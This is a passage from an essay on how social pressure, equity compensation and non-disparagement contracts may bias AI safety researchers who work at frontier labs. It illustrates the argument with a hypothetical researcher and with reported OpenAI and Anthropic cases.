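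This result weakens the usual account of lab jobs, which relies on employees having chosen their jobs freely, because free choice made no detectable difference in the experiment. The other result may be more relevant to Ruth. People who argue for something they oppose might persuade themselves a little, although the experiment can't rule out other explanations, such as a wish to appear consistent. If the effect is real, what Ruth writes after joining the lab would matter more than signing the contract. A safety researcher who spends a month drafting the lab's public argument for releasing a model is doing something quite like the essay task, but with much more effort and an expert audience. However, writing a short essay is very different from a career, and the replication doesn't show that years of work leave people's convictions unchanged.

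Sun's interviews suggest that people can also keep working at a lab while still worrying about AI. She spoke off the record with researchers at the leading labs, for about an hour each, and asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all had no idea. They expected mass job losses within a few years but were building the technology anyway. According to Qureshi's summary of Sun's account, their reasons included real optimism about humanity's future, a belief that the technology was coming regardless, and a wish to secure their own position before a "permanent underclass" formed.

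Festinger's theory allows for this, because the discomfort depends on how the conflicting beliefs weigh against the supporting ones, and a person can relieve it by adding support. If Ruth decides that AI will arrive on the same date with or without her, she can keep putting the risk at 20 per cent for the rest of her career and feel at ease, and her answer to a survey of risk estimates would look normal. Sun's evidence is limited. She spoke to friends and acquaintances as well as strangers, asked more about jobs than catastrophe, and didn't interview the same people before they joined. But her conversations were off the record, which brought her closer to people's honest private views than most outsiders get.

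Sun also met influential people in AI whose values had moved far from most people's. One was more worried that the "monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge after AI surpassed them. A researcher who felt that way might accept Ruth's 20 per cent but not regard the outcome as a catastrophe. Sun did not think this view was common inside the labs, and she reports nothing to suggest that working at one produces it.

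### Osmosis in both directions

Ruth's colleagues can make her less worried, but she can also influence them to worry more. In the August 2020 LessWrong discussion of OpenAI, a former MIRI employee who recommended working at the company called this influence "osmosis". This person suggested that many machine-learning researchers care mostly about technical problems and pick up their opinions on wider questions socially. Their view on who should control AI might then depend mainly on the people they eat lunch with. Expert 8, one of the advisers in 80,000 Hours' 2022 article, went further and argued that much of the benefit of safety researchers comes from their influence on the norms of their field and their employer rather than from their research.

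Suppose Ruth joins ten colleagues who all say 5 per cent, and after long discussion everyone settles on the average, about 6.4. Ruth has dropped by more than 13 points and each colleague has risen by less than one and a half, but the sum of their estimates is unchanged. This is a loss only if one very worried person does more good than ten slightly more worried ones. In a company of a thousand, each colleague would rise by about a seventieth of a point, which is too little to notice.

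Holly Elmore, who wants to rally the public against training ever larger AI models, wrote in a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that she had favoured putting safety people into OpenAI in 2016, when the companies were small and their culture was still open to influence. She now thought it absurd to expect one recruit to change a company of a thousand people with investors and rivals: "The influence goes entirely the other way." She called anyone who still took a lab job to gain influence "frogboiled", like the frog that fails to notice the water heating up. One reader replied that people at the labs did not strike them as inevitably corrupted, and asked what had led her to this view. In her answers to other readers, Elmore described how the companies had behaved, but she gave no example of an employee whose convictions had changed.

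The averaging model leaves out factors that favor each side. New recruits tend to defer to senior staff, so Ruth's opinion probably carries less than one-eleventh of the weight. But if the former MIRI employee was right, Ruth also holds her opinion more firmly than colleagues who picked theirs up in lunch conversations, and should be harder to persuade. A commenter on Ellen's post thought a worried engineer might persuade people more easily than a safety researcher could, because colleagues expect safety staff to worry. A reader of *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* fully accepted that lab employees "will be corrupted", but still expected the exchange to leave the world more concerned on balance. This reader assumed that the worried side was right and that lab staff respond to good arguments.

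Another critic, who tells software engineers never to work at a leading AI lab, described a drift in researchers' work that may not show up in their risk estimates. Commercial pressure favours safety research that also improves the product, so over several years a researcher's projects could move towards what the company finds useful even if her opinions don't change.

### Learning or drift

The best reply to all of this is that Ruth may have learned something, perhaps by watching some safety methods work better than she expected. It would be odd if her estimate hadn't moved at all. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a careers guide updated in 2024, warns recruits about changing their minds for reasons they would not endorse, but grants that colleagues may have good arguments. Even conformity can be reasonable, because if twenty competent people disagree with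 someone, that is evidence that she may be wrong, provided they reached their opinions independently.

Expert 4's description suggests that one way to tell learning from drift is to ask whether the Ruth of 2018 would have accepted the reasons that the Ruth of 2021 gives. If a safety method kept working on much larger models, the earlier Ruth would probably have counted that as a reason for optimism, but she would not have been impressed to hear that nobody serious worries about this any more. Intelligent people are good at finding respectable reasons after they have changed their minds, so the test works far better if she wrote down in advance what would change hers.

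The direction of the change can also help show whether it comes from learning. A person who reasons well cannot expect new evidence to make her less worried on average, because if she did, she should already be less worried. So if recruits can predict that the job will lower their estimates of risk, but see no reason to lower them now, they are expecting something other than learning to change their minds. This argument isn't conclusive, because a single piece of unexpected good news could reassure everyone at a lab at once. Over many years and several labs, though, the surprises should go both ways, and some people should become more worried.

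Outside experts can check some of this once a lab releases a system, because they can then study it too. If the insiders' private knowledge was reassuring, the outsiders should become calmer as well. Insiders who have learned more should also make better predictions about the next system, including where its safety training will fail. Ruth might learn from three years of experiments that alignment is easier than she thought, but she would learn very little from them about whether her own lab deserves more trust than its rivals. If both opinions have shifted in the direction more comfortable for her, the experiments can explain only the first shift. Neither Expert 1 nor Elmore made comparisons like these, so their claims are compatible with insiders having honestly learned a good deal.

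### Precautions

Expert 4 leaned towards recommending capabilities jobs as training, but only for people who keep socializing with some "AI x-risk worriers" (people worried about existential risk from AI) and keep reading new work on the subject. 80,000 Hours' careers guide likewise tells lab employees to keep friends outside the company, so that they don't talk only to people whose incomes depend on its success.

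Asch's work supports the advice about friends. In a 1955 article, "Opinions and Social Pressure", he reported that students went along with the majority only about a quarter as often when one other person in the room gave the right answer. Errors rose sharply if that partner later joined the majority, but less if the partner left the room. One worried friend might therefore help Ruth a great deal, and it might do less harm if that friend left than if she came to agree with the majority. The earlier arithmetic gives a smaller benefit. If a third of Ruth's conversations are with friends who stay at 20 per cent, she ends up at about 13 per cent after three years instead of 10.

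Friends who worry about AI also exert pressure. The reader who expected lab employees to be corrupted also thought that a wish to impress other worried people influenced most of the arguments against lab jobs. If Ruth would lose her friends by lowering her estimate, her still saying 20 per cent is no evidence that 20 is right. She needs someone who will ask for her reasons whether she raises or lowers her estimate.

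Reading critics is easier to arrange than talking with them, but probably less effective. Festinger's theory predicts that a researcher will put off the reading, and in Mallinson and Hatemi's experiment, written information changed far fewer minds than conversation did. The careers guide's suggestion that researchers spend some of their working time with an outside safety group seems more promising, because they would meet critics in person.

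Before joining, Ruth could take an afternoon to write a dated record of her estimate, her reasons, and the evidence that would raise or lower it. Like the forum user who wanted specific promises in 2022, a reader of Elmore's post proposed adding public "yellow lines", at which an employee would seriously consider reversing course, and "red lines", at which they had committed in advance to reversing it. The record would keep Ruth from misremembering what she used to think, but it wouldn't show whether a change was an improvement. A public commitment may also make it embarrassing to drop a belief that has turned out to be wrong.

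The careers guide also suggests that lab jobs suit people who are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. This advice is hard to follow, because the people it would exclude may be the least likely to recognise themselves. Intelligence and self-esteem don't help much in predicting who will conform. Franzen and Mader measured both, along with several personality traits, and only openness to experience was clearly related to conformity in the full sample.

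Expert 1's proposal, which depends less on self-knowledge, was for alignment researchers to spend some time at AI labs and some time elsewhere, such as at a safety-only organisation like Redwood Research, in a university group or working independently. Expert 1 was most enthusiastic about researchers who do this. Ruth would hear both sets of lunchtime conversations and find out whether her 10 per cent estimate changed when her colleagues did. If it climbed back to 20 within a few months, without any new evidence, she would have good reason to suspect that one group or the other had been influencing her. But this precaution is also easy to postpone. Expert 1 warned about the inertia of a comfortable role in which a researcher keeps getting promoted and never gets around to the most important safety work. Each extra year also usually increases the amount of money the researcher would give up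 by leaving.

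## Salary, equity and the cost of leaving

Money could affect Ruth through what she spends, shares she has yet to earn, and shares she already owns. A precaution that works against one of these may do nothing about another, though people tend to call all three "golden handcuffs".

The simplest way a high salary can make leaving harder is by raising a researcher's spending. Suppose a lab pays Ruth, a hypothetical safety researcher, $500,000 a year. If she lives on $100,000, savings of $600,000 would pay for six years of independent research. If she buys a house and her spending rises to $400,000, the same savings would last eighteen months, and a job at a safety nonprofit would not cover her bills.

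*Unvested equity* is the part of a share grant that an employee has not yet earned and loses on leaving. A common schedule at technology companies runs for four years with a one-year "cliff". A researcher with a $4 million grant on these terms would keep none of it if she left after eleven months, and $1 million if she left after twelve. She would earn the rest in small instalments over the next three years. Employers usually add new grants along the way, so an employee who leaves nearly always loses some unvested equity.

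A researcher keeps her *vested equity* when she resigns, so it doesn't make leaving more expensive, although OpenAI for some years threatened departing staff with losing it. Her wealth still rises and falls with the company's success and reputation, even after she has left. A former employee who advises a government on AI may therefore have more money at stake in the company's success than a current employee who joined last month.

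### From salaries to profit units

OpenAI didn't give employees equity at first. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post, one person who worked there in 2017 recalled having none. Some salaries were still large. OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever, its research director, more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to "A.I. Researchers Are Making More Than $1 Million, Even at a Nonprofit", a 2018 *New York Times* article by Cade Metz. Unlike equity, though, a salary doesn't rise automatically when investors value the employer more highly.

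When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in March 2019, it introduced what it called "startup-like equity". Employees received *profit participation units*, which, according to Sherwood News, gave them a claim on the for-profit subsidiary's profits instead of ordinary stock. For a time, staff units could grow to no more than ten times their original value, so a grant worth $2 million could pay at most $20 million. OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring removed that limit.

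OpenAI's staff have never been able to sell their stock on an exchange, so they have to wait for a *tender offer*, in which investors buy from employees on terms the company arranges. *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* (Victor and Woo) describes an early one that took months to negotiate. In December 2024, according to Fortune (2024), the Japanese investor SoftBank planned to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock from roughly 400 current and former employees. Only people who had received their stock more than two years earlier could take part. In October 2025, more than 600 people sold about $6.6 billion of stock, or $11 million each on average. According to Particle.news, OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million, about 75 people reached it, and early grants had grown more than 100-fold in value.

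Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a wealth adviser's brochure for employees, warns that a lock-up period could delay share sales further even after a public listing. Between sales, someone can own shares worth a fortune but be unable to use them to pay rent. This is bad for independent judgement because it combines the interests of a rich shareholder with the insecurity of someone who needs a salary.

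### What employees hold now

Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, put OpenAI's value in November at about two and a half times its value a year earlier. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*, Altman had recently said the company would not go public in 2026, so its staff still depend on arranged share sales. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion.

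At that price, Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*). The average is misleading because early staff own far more than recent recruits. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and 600 early ones have more than $100 million. Fore gives a lower count for the top group, at least 400. Much of the wealth comes from very recent growth. The company's filing listed about 1.8 billion staff options to buy shares at an average of $2.91 each, along with 1.1 billion awards of other kinds.

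Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Someone with the average holding, fully vested, could have received $4.4 million before tax on the first day and could receive about $15 million more later if the share price is the same.

A person with $4 million in the bank does not need a salary, so having that much money should make it easier to resign. Many long-serving staff at Anthropic probably now depend little on their pay but have a very large financial interest in the share price. A new recruit with a large mortgage and no vested equity depends heavily on the salary and has little stake in the share price.

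### What a critical blog post might cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth has $2 million of unvested equity and thinks that publishing a criticism of her lab carries a 10 per cent chance of dismissal. Her expected loss is 10 per cent of $2 million, or $200,000. A loss that large could make a researcher hesitate even if she isn't greedy.

The estimate is too high if Ruth could easily find similar work. If a rival offered her a $1.5 million grant, she would stand to lose $500,000, and the expected loss would fall to $50,000. The estimate is also too high if she was likely to resign before the shares vested. But it is too low if the shares are most of what she will ever own, since most people would rather pay $200,000 than take a one-in-ten chance of losing nearly everything. It also leaves out lesser penalties, such as a smaller grant next year, and it covers only one post, while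 Ruth used to publish a few times a year. Three posts, each with a separate 10 per cent risk, would give her a 27 per cent chance of dismissal.

Vesting schedules add to the problem by giving researchers a reason to delay speaking out. If a researcher's $2 million in equity vests evenly over two years, waiting twelve months halves her expected loss, so waiting will nearly always look sensible. After a year she will probably have a new grant, which gives her another reason to wait.

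Vested shares hardly affect this calculation. If Ruth also owns $5 million of vested stock and her post somehow lowers the company's value by 0.01%, she loses $500, which is too little to deter even a shareholder who cares only about money.

Ruth does this arithmetic only after she has decided that there is something to criticise. A financial stake could influence her earlier, while she is judging whether a set of test results is alarming, and she wouldn't experience that influence as a cost.

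### Judging with a stake

Real cases are hard to interpret. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman reinstated him and resigned. A share sale at a valuation of about $86 billion was pending, and many employees stood to lose a lot of money if it collapsed. But they also liked Altman, resented a decision that the board had barely explained, and could see their colleagues signing. Each of these was a reason to sign, so we can't tell from the letter how much the money mattered.

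Experiments can hold the evidence fixed and change only a person's stake in it. Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman did this in "Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias" (2010). Participants read the same information about a company for sale, some as the buyer or seller and others as an auditor working for one side. The auditors gave a public valuation and then a private estimate, for which the researchers paid them more the closer they came to the view of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still gave higher private estimates than the buyers' auditors. An earlier account of this research, "Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits" (2002) by Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore, put that gap at 30 per cent.

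The private estimates make this study more relevant to belief than Solomon Asch's line-judging experiments. The auditors had reason to drop the slant once their client could no longer see it, but they kept it, so they had probably come to believe their own valuations. It isn't clear that money caused this. The 2002 article also describes another study, in which 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30 per cent more likely to approve the accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor. Nobody's income depended on the answer, so imagining that they worked for one side was enough to bias their judgement. This suggests that a researcher who gave up all her shares would lose only part of the bias.

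In an experiment described in Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein's review "Explaining Bargaining Impasse" (1997), opposing sides' predictions differed more when participants knew their roles before reading the evidence. Pairs of participants read the file of a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and each privately predicted what the judge would award, with a small bonus for accuracy. In 47 pairs who knew their roles before reading, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,600 higher than the defendants', and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. In another 47 pairs who learned their roles only after reading, the predictions differed by about $6,900, and 6 per cent failed to settle.

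So a financial interest seems to bias people mostly while they are taking in the evidence. Ruth studied the arguments about AI risk before a lab offered her anything, which should partly protect her old opinions, but it won't protect her opinion of a model she first tests in 2021. A graduate who first learns about the subject as a shareholder has even less protection.

Babcock and Loewenstein also report that telling people about the bias did not reduce it, though they learned to expect it in their opponents. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better, shrinking the gap between the two sides from about $21,800 to about $4,700. A lab employee could do the same by writing down the best reasons to think her company is making things worse. The experiment lasted one session and involved a few dollars, so nobody knows whether the exercise would work for someone who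 has spent years at a lab and has several million dollars at stake.

### Why disclosure may not help

The usual advice to someone with a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested the effect of disclosure in "The Dirt on Coming Clean" (2005). Students who had seen a jar of coins briefly from a distance guessed its value, with advice from students who had examined it closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know this, and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers discounted the advice after the disclosure, but not by enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their guesses averaged roughly $18, compared with $17 without disclosure and $14 when advisers were paid for accuracy.

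The advisers may have felt that it was acceptable to mislead a listener who had been warned, or may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. Ruth signs her posts and has a reputation to protect, so she might well behave better than an anonymous student. But her readers would have the same difficulty as the guessers. If she discloses that she owns shares, they know that she may be biased but not by how much. The disclosure helps Ruth even less, because she has to rely on her own judgement every day and can't discount it by reading her own disclosure.

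Disclosure seems more useful when people can also get rid of the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein found in "Nothing to Declare" (2014) that advisers who had to disclose a conflict tended to avoid it when they could.

Both labs have recognised that a financial stake can bias the people who oversee them. OpenAI's 2019 rules barred board members with a stake from certain votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, says that the trust with power to choose most of its board should consist of "financially disinterested trustees". But the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If so, people with a financial stake in Anthropic still have the final say.

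### Which way does money push?

A lab's shareholders may want AI to look less frightening, but money could also distort beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive. In "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019), Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued that incentives in the field favour predictions that it will arrive soon. A project has to seem important to attract money, and it seems more important if success is near. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted a simulated human brain within ten years. His Human Brain Project later won over a billion euros from the European Union, though many people considered the project a failure long before the deadline.

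Taylor argued that secrecy keeps outsiders from checking such predictions. An organisation can say that AI is coming within twenty years but that it can't reveal its reasons, because sharing them would help others build it sooner. Taylor thought that most of the people involved were deceiving themselves, not consciously lying, and described AI researchers scolding critics for going to the press or for offering no alternative.

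Scott Alexander objected that Taylor had looked at only one side. He compared the essay to calling the Democratic Party a scam because family loyalty and campaign advertisements bias people towards it, without asking whether the same is true of Republicans. He thought someone could have written an equally persuasive essay about biases towards distant predictions, so the examples should not change anyone's mind. Taylor doubted that anyone could have done so without lying, but conceded that it was impossible to prove that no equally strong case existed. Taylor added that a court doesn't refuse to hear one side just because a lawyer could always argue the other. Alexander also suggested surveying AI researchers about which opinions they would feel uncomfortable stating.

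Alexander was right about what the examples could prove, and his survey would have been a better test. Taylor also saw no merit in the technical arguments that powerful AI was close, but AI has advanced very fast since 2019, which counts against that part of Taylor's view. The incentive may still have been real, since people can have a financial reason to say something true.

The two suspicions are also compatible. A lab's investors do best if AI becomes powerful soon and is safe enough to sell, so financial incentives should push Ruth towards predicting powerful AI sooner and estimating lower risks. Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing fits this fairly well. He found that it makes self-improving AI central to the business plan, mentions existential risk only briefly, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". But a prospectus is a sales document and may not reflect what the staff believe.

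Critics outside the labs have incentives too. A safety nonprofit raises money from donors who think the risk is high, and an employee who came to doubt this would put their own job at risk. The sums are much smaller than at the labs, but a $120,000 salary may matter more to someone with no savings than another $1 million does to someone who has $40 million.

### Money and the end of the world

Perhaps financial incentives shouldn't sway people who expect a catastrophe. A commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* wished people would realise how useless money will be once AI far surpasses humans, because either everyone will die or everyone will live in a utopia where old fortunes are unlikely to matter.

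Others in the thread replied that people care how they and their families live over the next few decades, and that wealth will stop mattering only if those who have it agree to give up their advantage, which they may not. They added that money can also pay for safety work now, which is a respectable reason for wanting more of it. One commenter offered to bet on whether wealth would still matter, giving one share of a stock fund today in return for three shares six months after the world economy had grown tenfold, provided humanity was still alive.

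Ruth's own estimate gives the objection little support. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent, which reduces her expected loss only from $200,000 to $160,000. For the loss to be close to zero, she would also have to be confident that the utopia will come if catastrophe doesn't.

Her interest in staying alive gives her little selfish reason to speak out either. If her blog post would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, and she values her own life at $10 million, the post is worth $10 to her personally. She would bear the whole financial loss, while nearly all of the benefit would go to other people. She may still publish, because many people who worry about AI care a great deal about strangers, but the money can still matter to her even if she believes in doom.

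### Staying able to leave

In a 2022 article by 80,000 Hours, an anonymous adviser called Expert 10 told people in capabilities jobs to avoid any "financial or psychological situation" that would make it too hard to switch to work more exclusively focused on doing good. The expert also told them to constantly ask themselves whether they could still switch, and whether their current decisions were making it harder.

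This is good advice about spending. Ruth can check it by working out from her bank statements how many months she could live without the lab's pay, and whether a nonprofit salary would cover her costs. It also helps a little with unvested shares, if she leaves them out of her plans until they vest. But it does nothing about the way a stake affects judgement. Someone who can afford to leave may still see no reason to, because they have read all the evidence as a shareholder.

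Expert 10 added that criticism is far more powerful when it comes from a high performer, and recommended spending at least 95 per cent of working time on doing the job well and the rest on watching what the company does and speaking up when unhappy with it. But companies give their best people the largest grants, so as Ruth's criticism becomes more influential inside the lab, it is also likely to cost her more.

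### Selling, pledging and giving away

Selling the shares is the cleanest remedy, where the company allows it. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and became head of research at METR, which tests AI systems, including OpenAI's, for dangerous abilities. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Barnes described selling all of the OpenAI equity in 2023 to minimise any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. Barnes would have sold sooner, but OpenAI offered only occasional chances to sell and refused to let Barnes donate the equity or give it to another employee. Barnes had instead made a legally binding pledge in September 2021 to donate 80 per cent of it.

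Pledging to donate 80 per cent of her equity reduces a researcher's personal interest in the company's success without removing it. If she held $1 million in shares, a 10 per cent fall in the price would cost her $100,000 without the pledge and $20,000 with it, and the charities would lose the other $80,000. If she cares about the charities, she still has a reason to want the company to prosper. She can feel proud of that reason, which might make it harder to notice than greed.

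OpenAI has evidently loosened its rules since then. Particle.news reports that around the time of the October 2025 sale, many employees moved their remaining holdings into donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants to charities. These gifts are hard to take back, but if the fund keeps the shares, the size of the eventual grants still depends on the company's value.

Anthropic encourages employees to give to charity by matching their donations. Those who joined before about mid-2024 could pledge up to half of their equity, and the company would add three times as much. Later recruits get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter of theirs. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the cost was visible in the accounts the company showed prospective investors before its listing.

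The match probably does a lot of good for charities, but it is a strange remedy for a conflict of interest. Suppose an early employee has $20 million in shares and pledges half. She keeps $10 million, and her chosen charities will receive the other $10 million plus $30 million from the company. If the match rises and falls with the share price, the pledge halves her own financial stake in Anthropic but raises the total amount of money she cares about that depends on the company's success from $20 million to $50 million.

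The recipients may also have a conflict of interest. If much of this money goes to AI safety groups, some of the people best placed to criticise Anthropic will have budgets that depend on its share price. Ben Hoffman made a similar complaint in 2017 about critics of OpenAI who shared a funder with it.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Fore puts each founder's stake at about $19.9 billion, so each would keep roughly $4 billion. Even then, each founder would have a much larger personal financial interest in the company than almost any employee.

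A researcher could also refuse equity from the start. One who joined Anthropic publicly considered this and decided to accept the shares for now, while admitting that they could bias decisions about safety. The reasons included the good that donations might do, help for family, and more freedom in choosing future work. The last reason reverses Expert 10's advice, since shares that someone can sell may let them leave. The same researcher noted that cash salaries also create a conflict, because an employee may not want to risk their salary by annoying people.

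Paying safety staff the full value of their shares in cash would arguably be fairer than having them give up their equity without compensation. If they gave it up while their colleagues kept theirs, safety jobs would pay far less than capabilities jobs, and people who care about both money and safety would drift towards the better-paid work. With cash, Ruth would have no financial stake in the lab's share price, though she could still get used to a high salary and feel loyal to her team.

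Barnes could not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting a decision about what to say. This is weak evidence, because if the bias works as the experiments suggest, people would not notice it and so could not recall it later. Barnes thought that having signed an agreement with OpenAI when leaving, and wanting a reputation for honoring signed agreements, had probably made some difference.

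## Confidentiality and non-disparagement contracts

The agreement Barnes signed on leaving OpenAI contained a *non-disparagement clause*, a promise not to criticise the company, even using public information. AI labs also have staff sign *confidentiality agreements*, which forbid them to disclose what they learn on the job. People often call both "NDAs", but they forbid different things.

Suppose Ruth has left her lab and wants to write, "The safety report the company published last week is too thin to justify releasing this model." A confidentiality agreement allows this, because anyone can read the report, but a non-disparagement clause does not. If she wrote, "The next model has passed all its safety tests," she would disparage nobody but would break confidentiality. If she wrote, "The model failed two safety tests that the report leaves out," she would break both promises. The public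 would learn most from this last statement, but confidentiality would still forbid it if the company cancelled the non-disparagement clause. Barnes, who put confidentiality first among the pressures against criticising labs, pointed out in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that a non-disparagement clause only matters for criticism based on public information.

Even people who distrust AI labs mostly accept that the labs need to keep some secrets. A lab has to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has them can run it. It also has good reason to hide a flaw in its safeguards until the flaw is fixed. If a test shows how a model could help someone make a biological weapon, publishing the details could help an attacker.

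Safety is also a reason to keep capabilities findings secret, since careless teams could copy them. Scott Alexander raised this objection to OpenAI's original plan to publish its work. Outside testers have to agree to secrecy too, because a lab won't show unreleased systems to people who might describe them in public. A user in the *Non-Disparagement Canaries* thread asked whether opponents of publishing AI research should welcome such contracts. Someone answered that they would support contracts against spreading capabilities insights, but not contracts against criticising AI organisations, especially surprise ones.

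These reasons apply much better to Ruth's knowledge of training methods than to her knowledge of the two failed tests, but a broad confidentiality agreement covers both. She could reveal that the model had failed the tests without helping anyone build or steal it.

### What silence is worth

On 30 August 2022, the LessWrong user Vaniver commented in a discussion of OpenAI's merits that the non-disparagement agreements people had signed with the company were somewhat troubling, because many of those who knew it best could not write critical comments even if they wanted to. Their silence was therefore weaker evidence that they had no criticisms than it seemed.

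Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much weaker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain former employee has serious criticisms. People with serious criticisms publish them 40 per cent of the time, so they stay silent 60 per cent of the time. People without any are always silent. If this former employee says nothing, the chance that they are a critic is

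(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 37.5%.

So silence is mildly reassuring. Now suppose that a contract cuts the rate at which critics speak from 40 per cent to 5. The calculation becomes

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.475 ÷ 0.975 ≈ 48.7%.

Suppose a lab has 500 former employees and half of them are critics. About 100 would speak out without a non-disparagement contract, but only 12 or 13 would with one. An outsider who knows about the contract, and who starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular former employee is a critic, learns almost nothing from that person's silence. An outsider who doesn't know about the contract might conclude that nearly everyone left happy.

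If the contract is secret, outsiders don't know which calculation to use. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that the former employee signed one should put the chance that the employee has serious criticisms at about 44 per cent. That estimate is too high if the employee is free to speak and too low if the employee is not.

In terms of Ruth's three possible outcomes, a contract like this makes a belief she still holds look like one she has lost. It also has this effect after she has left the lab, when outsiders would most expect to hear from her.

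### How people left OpenAI

Vaniver's remark attracted little attention. The terms became widely known in May 2024, when *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described the papers that OpenAI gave to departing staff. According to a passage that Futurism reprinted, staff had to promise not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging the agreement would break it. On 22 May, Vox published a set of the documents.

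When employees with equity joined, a line in their paperwork said they would have to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their equity, including vested units. A release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, and few employees seem to have given the line much thought.

When they left, they found that the release contained much more. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* quotes its main terms. Signatories could not make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. A true statement can be derogatory, so on a literal reading the clause covered accurate criticism. They also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever", and anyone who broke the agreement would be liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". If a blog post cost a company worth $80 billion even a thousandth of its value,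 the damages would be $80 million. In exchange, OpenAI offered them only equity they had already earned.

In at least two cases, OpenAI also gave people only seven days to sign and resisted when they asked for more time to find a lawyer. After one former employee declined to sign and got legal advice, OpenAI stopped saying that it could cancel his equity and said instead that it would exclude him from future tender offers. He would have kept his equity but had no practical way to sell it.

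The threat gave someone in Ruth's position a financial reason to keep quiet. Vested equity normally gives a former employee little such reason, but OpenAI made it depend on a promise not to criticize the company. It also demanded the promise when many people would have had no particular criticism in mind, so they seemed to give up nothing by signing.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he was risking at nearly $2 million. OpenAI eventually backed down, but he couldn't have known that it would. He is the best-known person to have refused, and because he hadn't signed, he was free to talk about the agreement.

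The day after Piper's article appeared, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that its exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he hadn't known about it. He called it one of the few times he had been embarrassed running the company. Leaked documents made it harder to believe that he hadn't known. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that threatened departing staff's equity. Altman's signature was on incorporation documents from April 2023 that let the company cancel vested equity if a former employee didn't sign a release. Chief executives sign many documents without reading them closely, so the signature doesn't prove that he knew. But OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month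 before the article appeared. The company was still sending out papers of this kind in late April.

OpenAI then announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, except where the company had also promised not to disparage the employee.

OpenAI did not release everyone in the same way. People who left in its nonprofit years, before 2019, had no equity for it to threaten, though some had signed non-disparagement agreements anyway. Piper reported in the *Non-Disparagement Canaries* thread that everyone known to have signed since 2019 had received a release email, except those with mutual agreements. People who left earlier did not reliably get one, but could get a release by asking.

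The emails differed as well. In some, OpenAI said it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than ending it. One person who had worked there in 2017 received an email that ended the ban on criticism but did not mention the secrecy clause. This person wanted to announce the release but felt unable to, because doing so would reveal that the agreement had existed. They got permission only after another email to the company.

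Piper believed that Ilya Sutskever had a mutual non-disparagement agreement and that Anthropic's leaders probably did. If so, the people who left OpenAI to found its main rival may still be unable to criticize OpenAI publicly. Outsiders could then infer even less from their silence about OpenAI than from most people's.

### Who signed, and how much it mattered

*Non-Disparagement Canaries* estimates that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. At the time of the count, only five had publicly said that OpenAI had released them. The estimate uses a list of former staff and assumes that most of them gave in to pressure to sign. It could be too low because the list is incomplete, or too high if fewer people signed than it assumes. Geoffrey Irving, Chris Painter and Remco Zwetsloot all appeared in an early version of the post as possible signatories and then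 reported that they had never signed. Irving had left before any of his equity vested, and Piper took his case as a sign that OpenAI had not imposed the agreement on everyone throughout the period.

The post's main concern was former OpenAI staff whose new jobs involved evaluating AI companies. It named people at the American and British government AI safety institutes and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems. They might have promised never to criticise OpenAI, and if so, they had also promised not to tell their new employers about the agreement.

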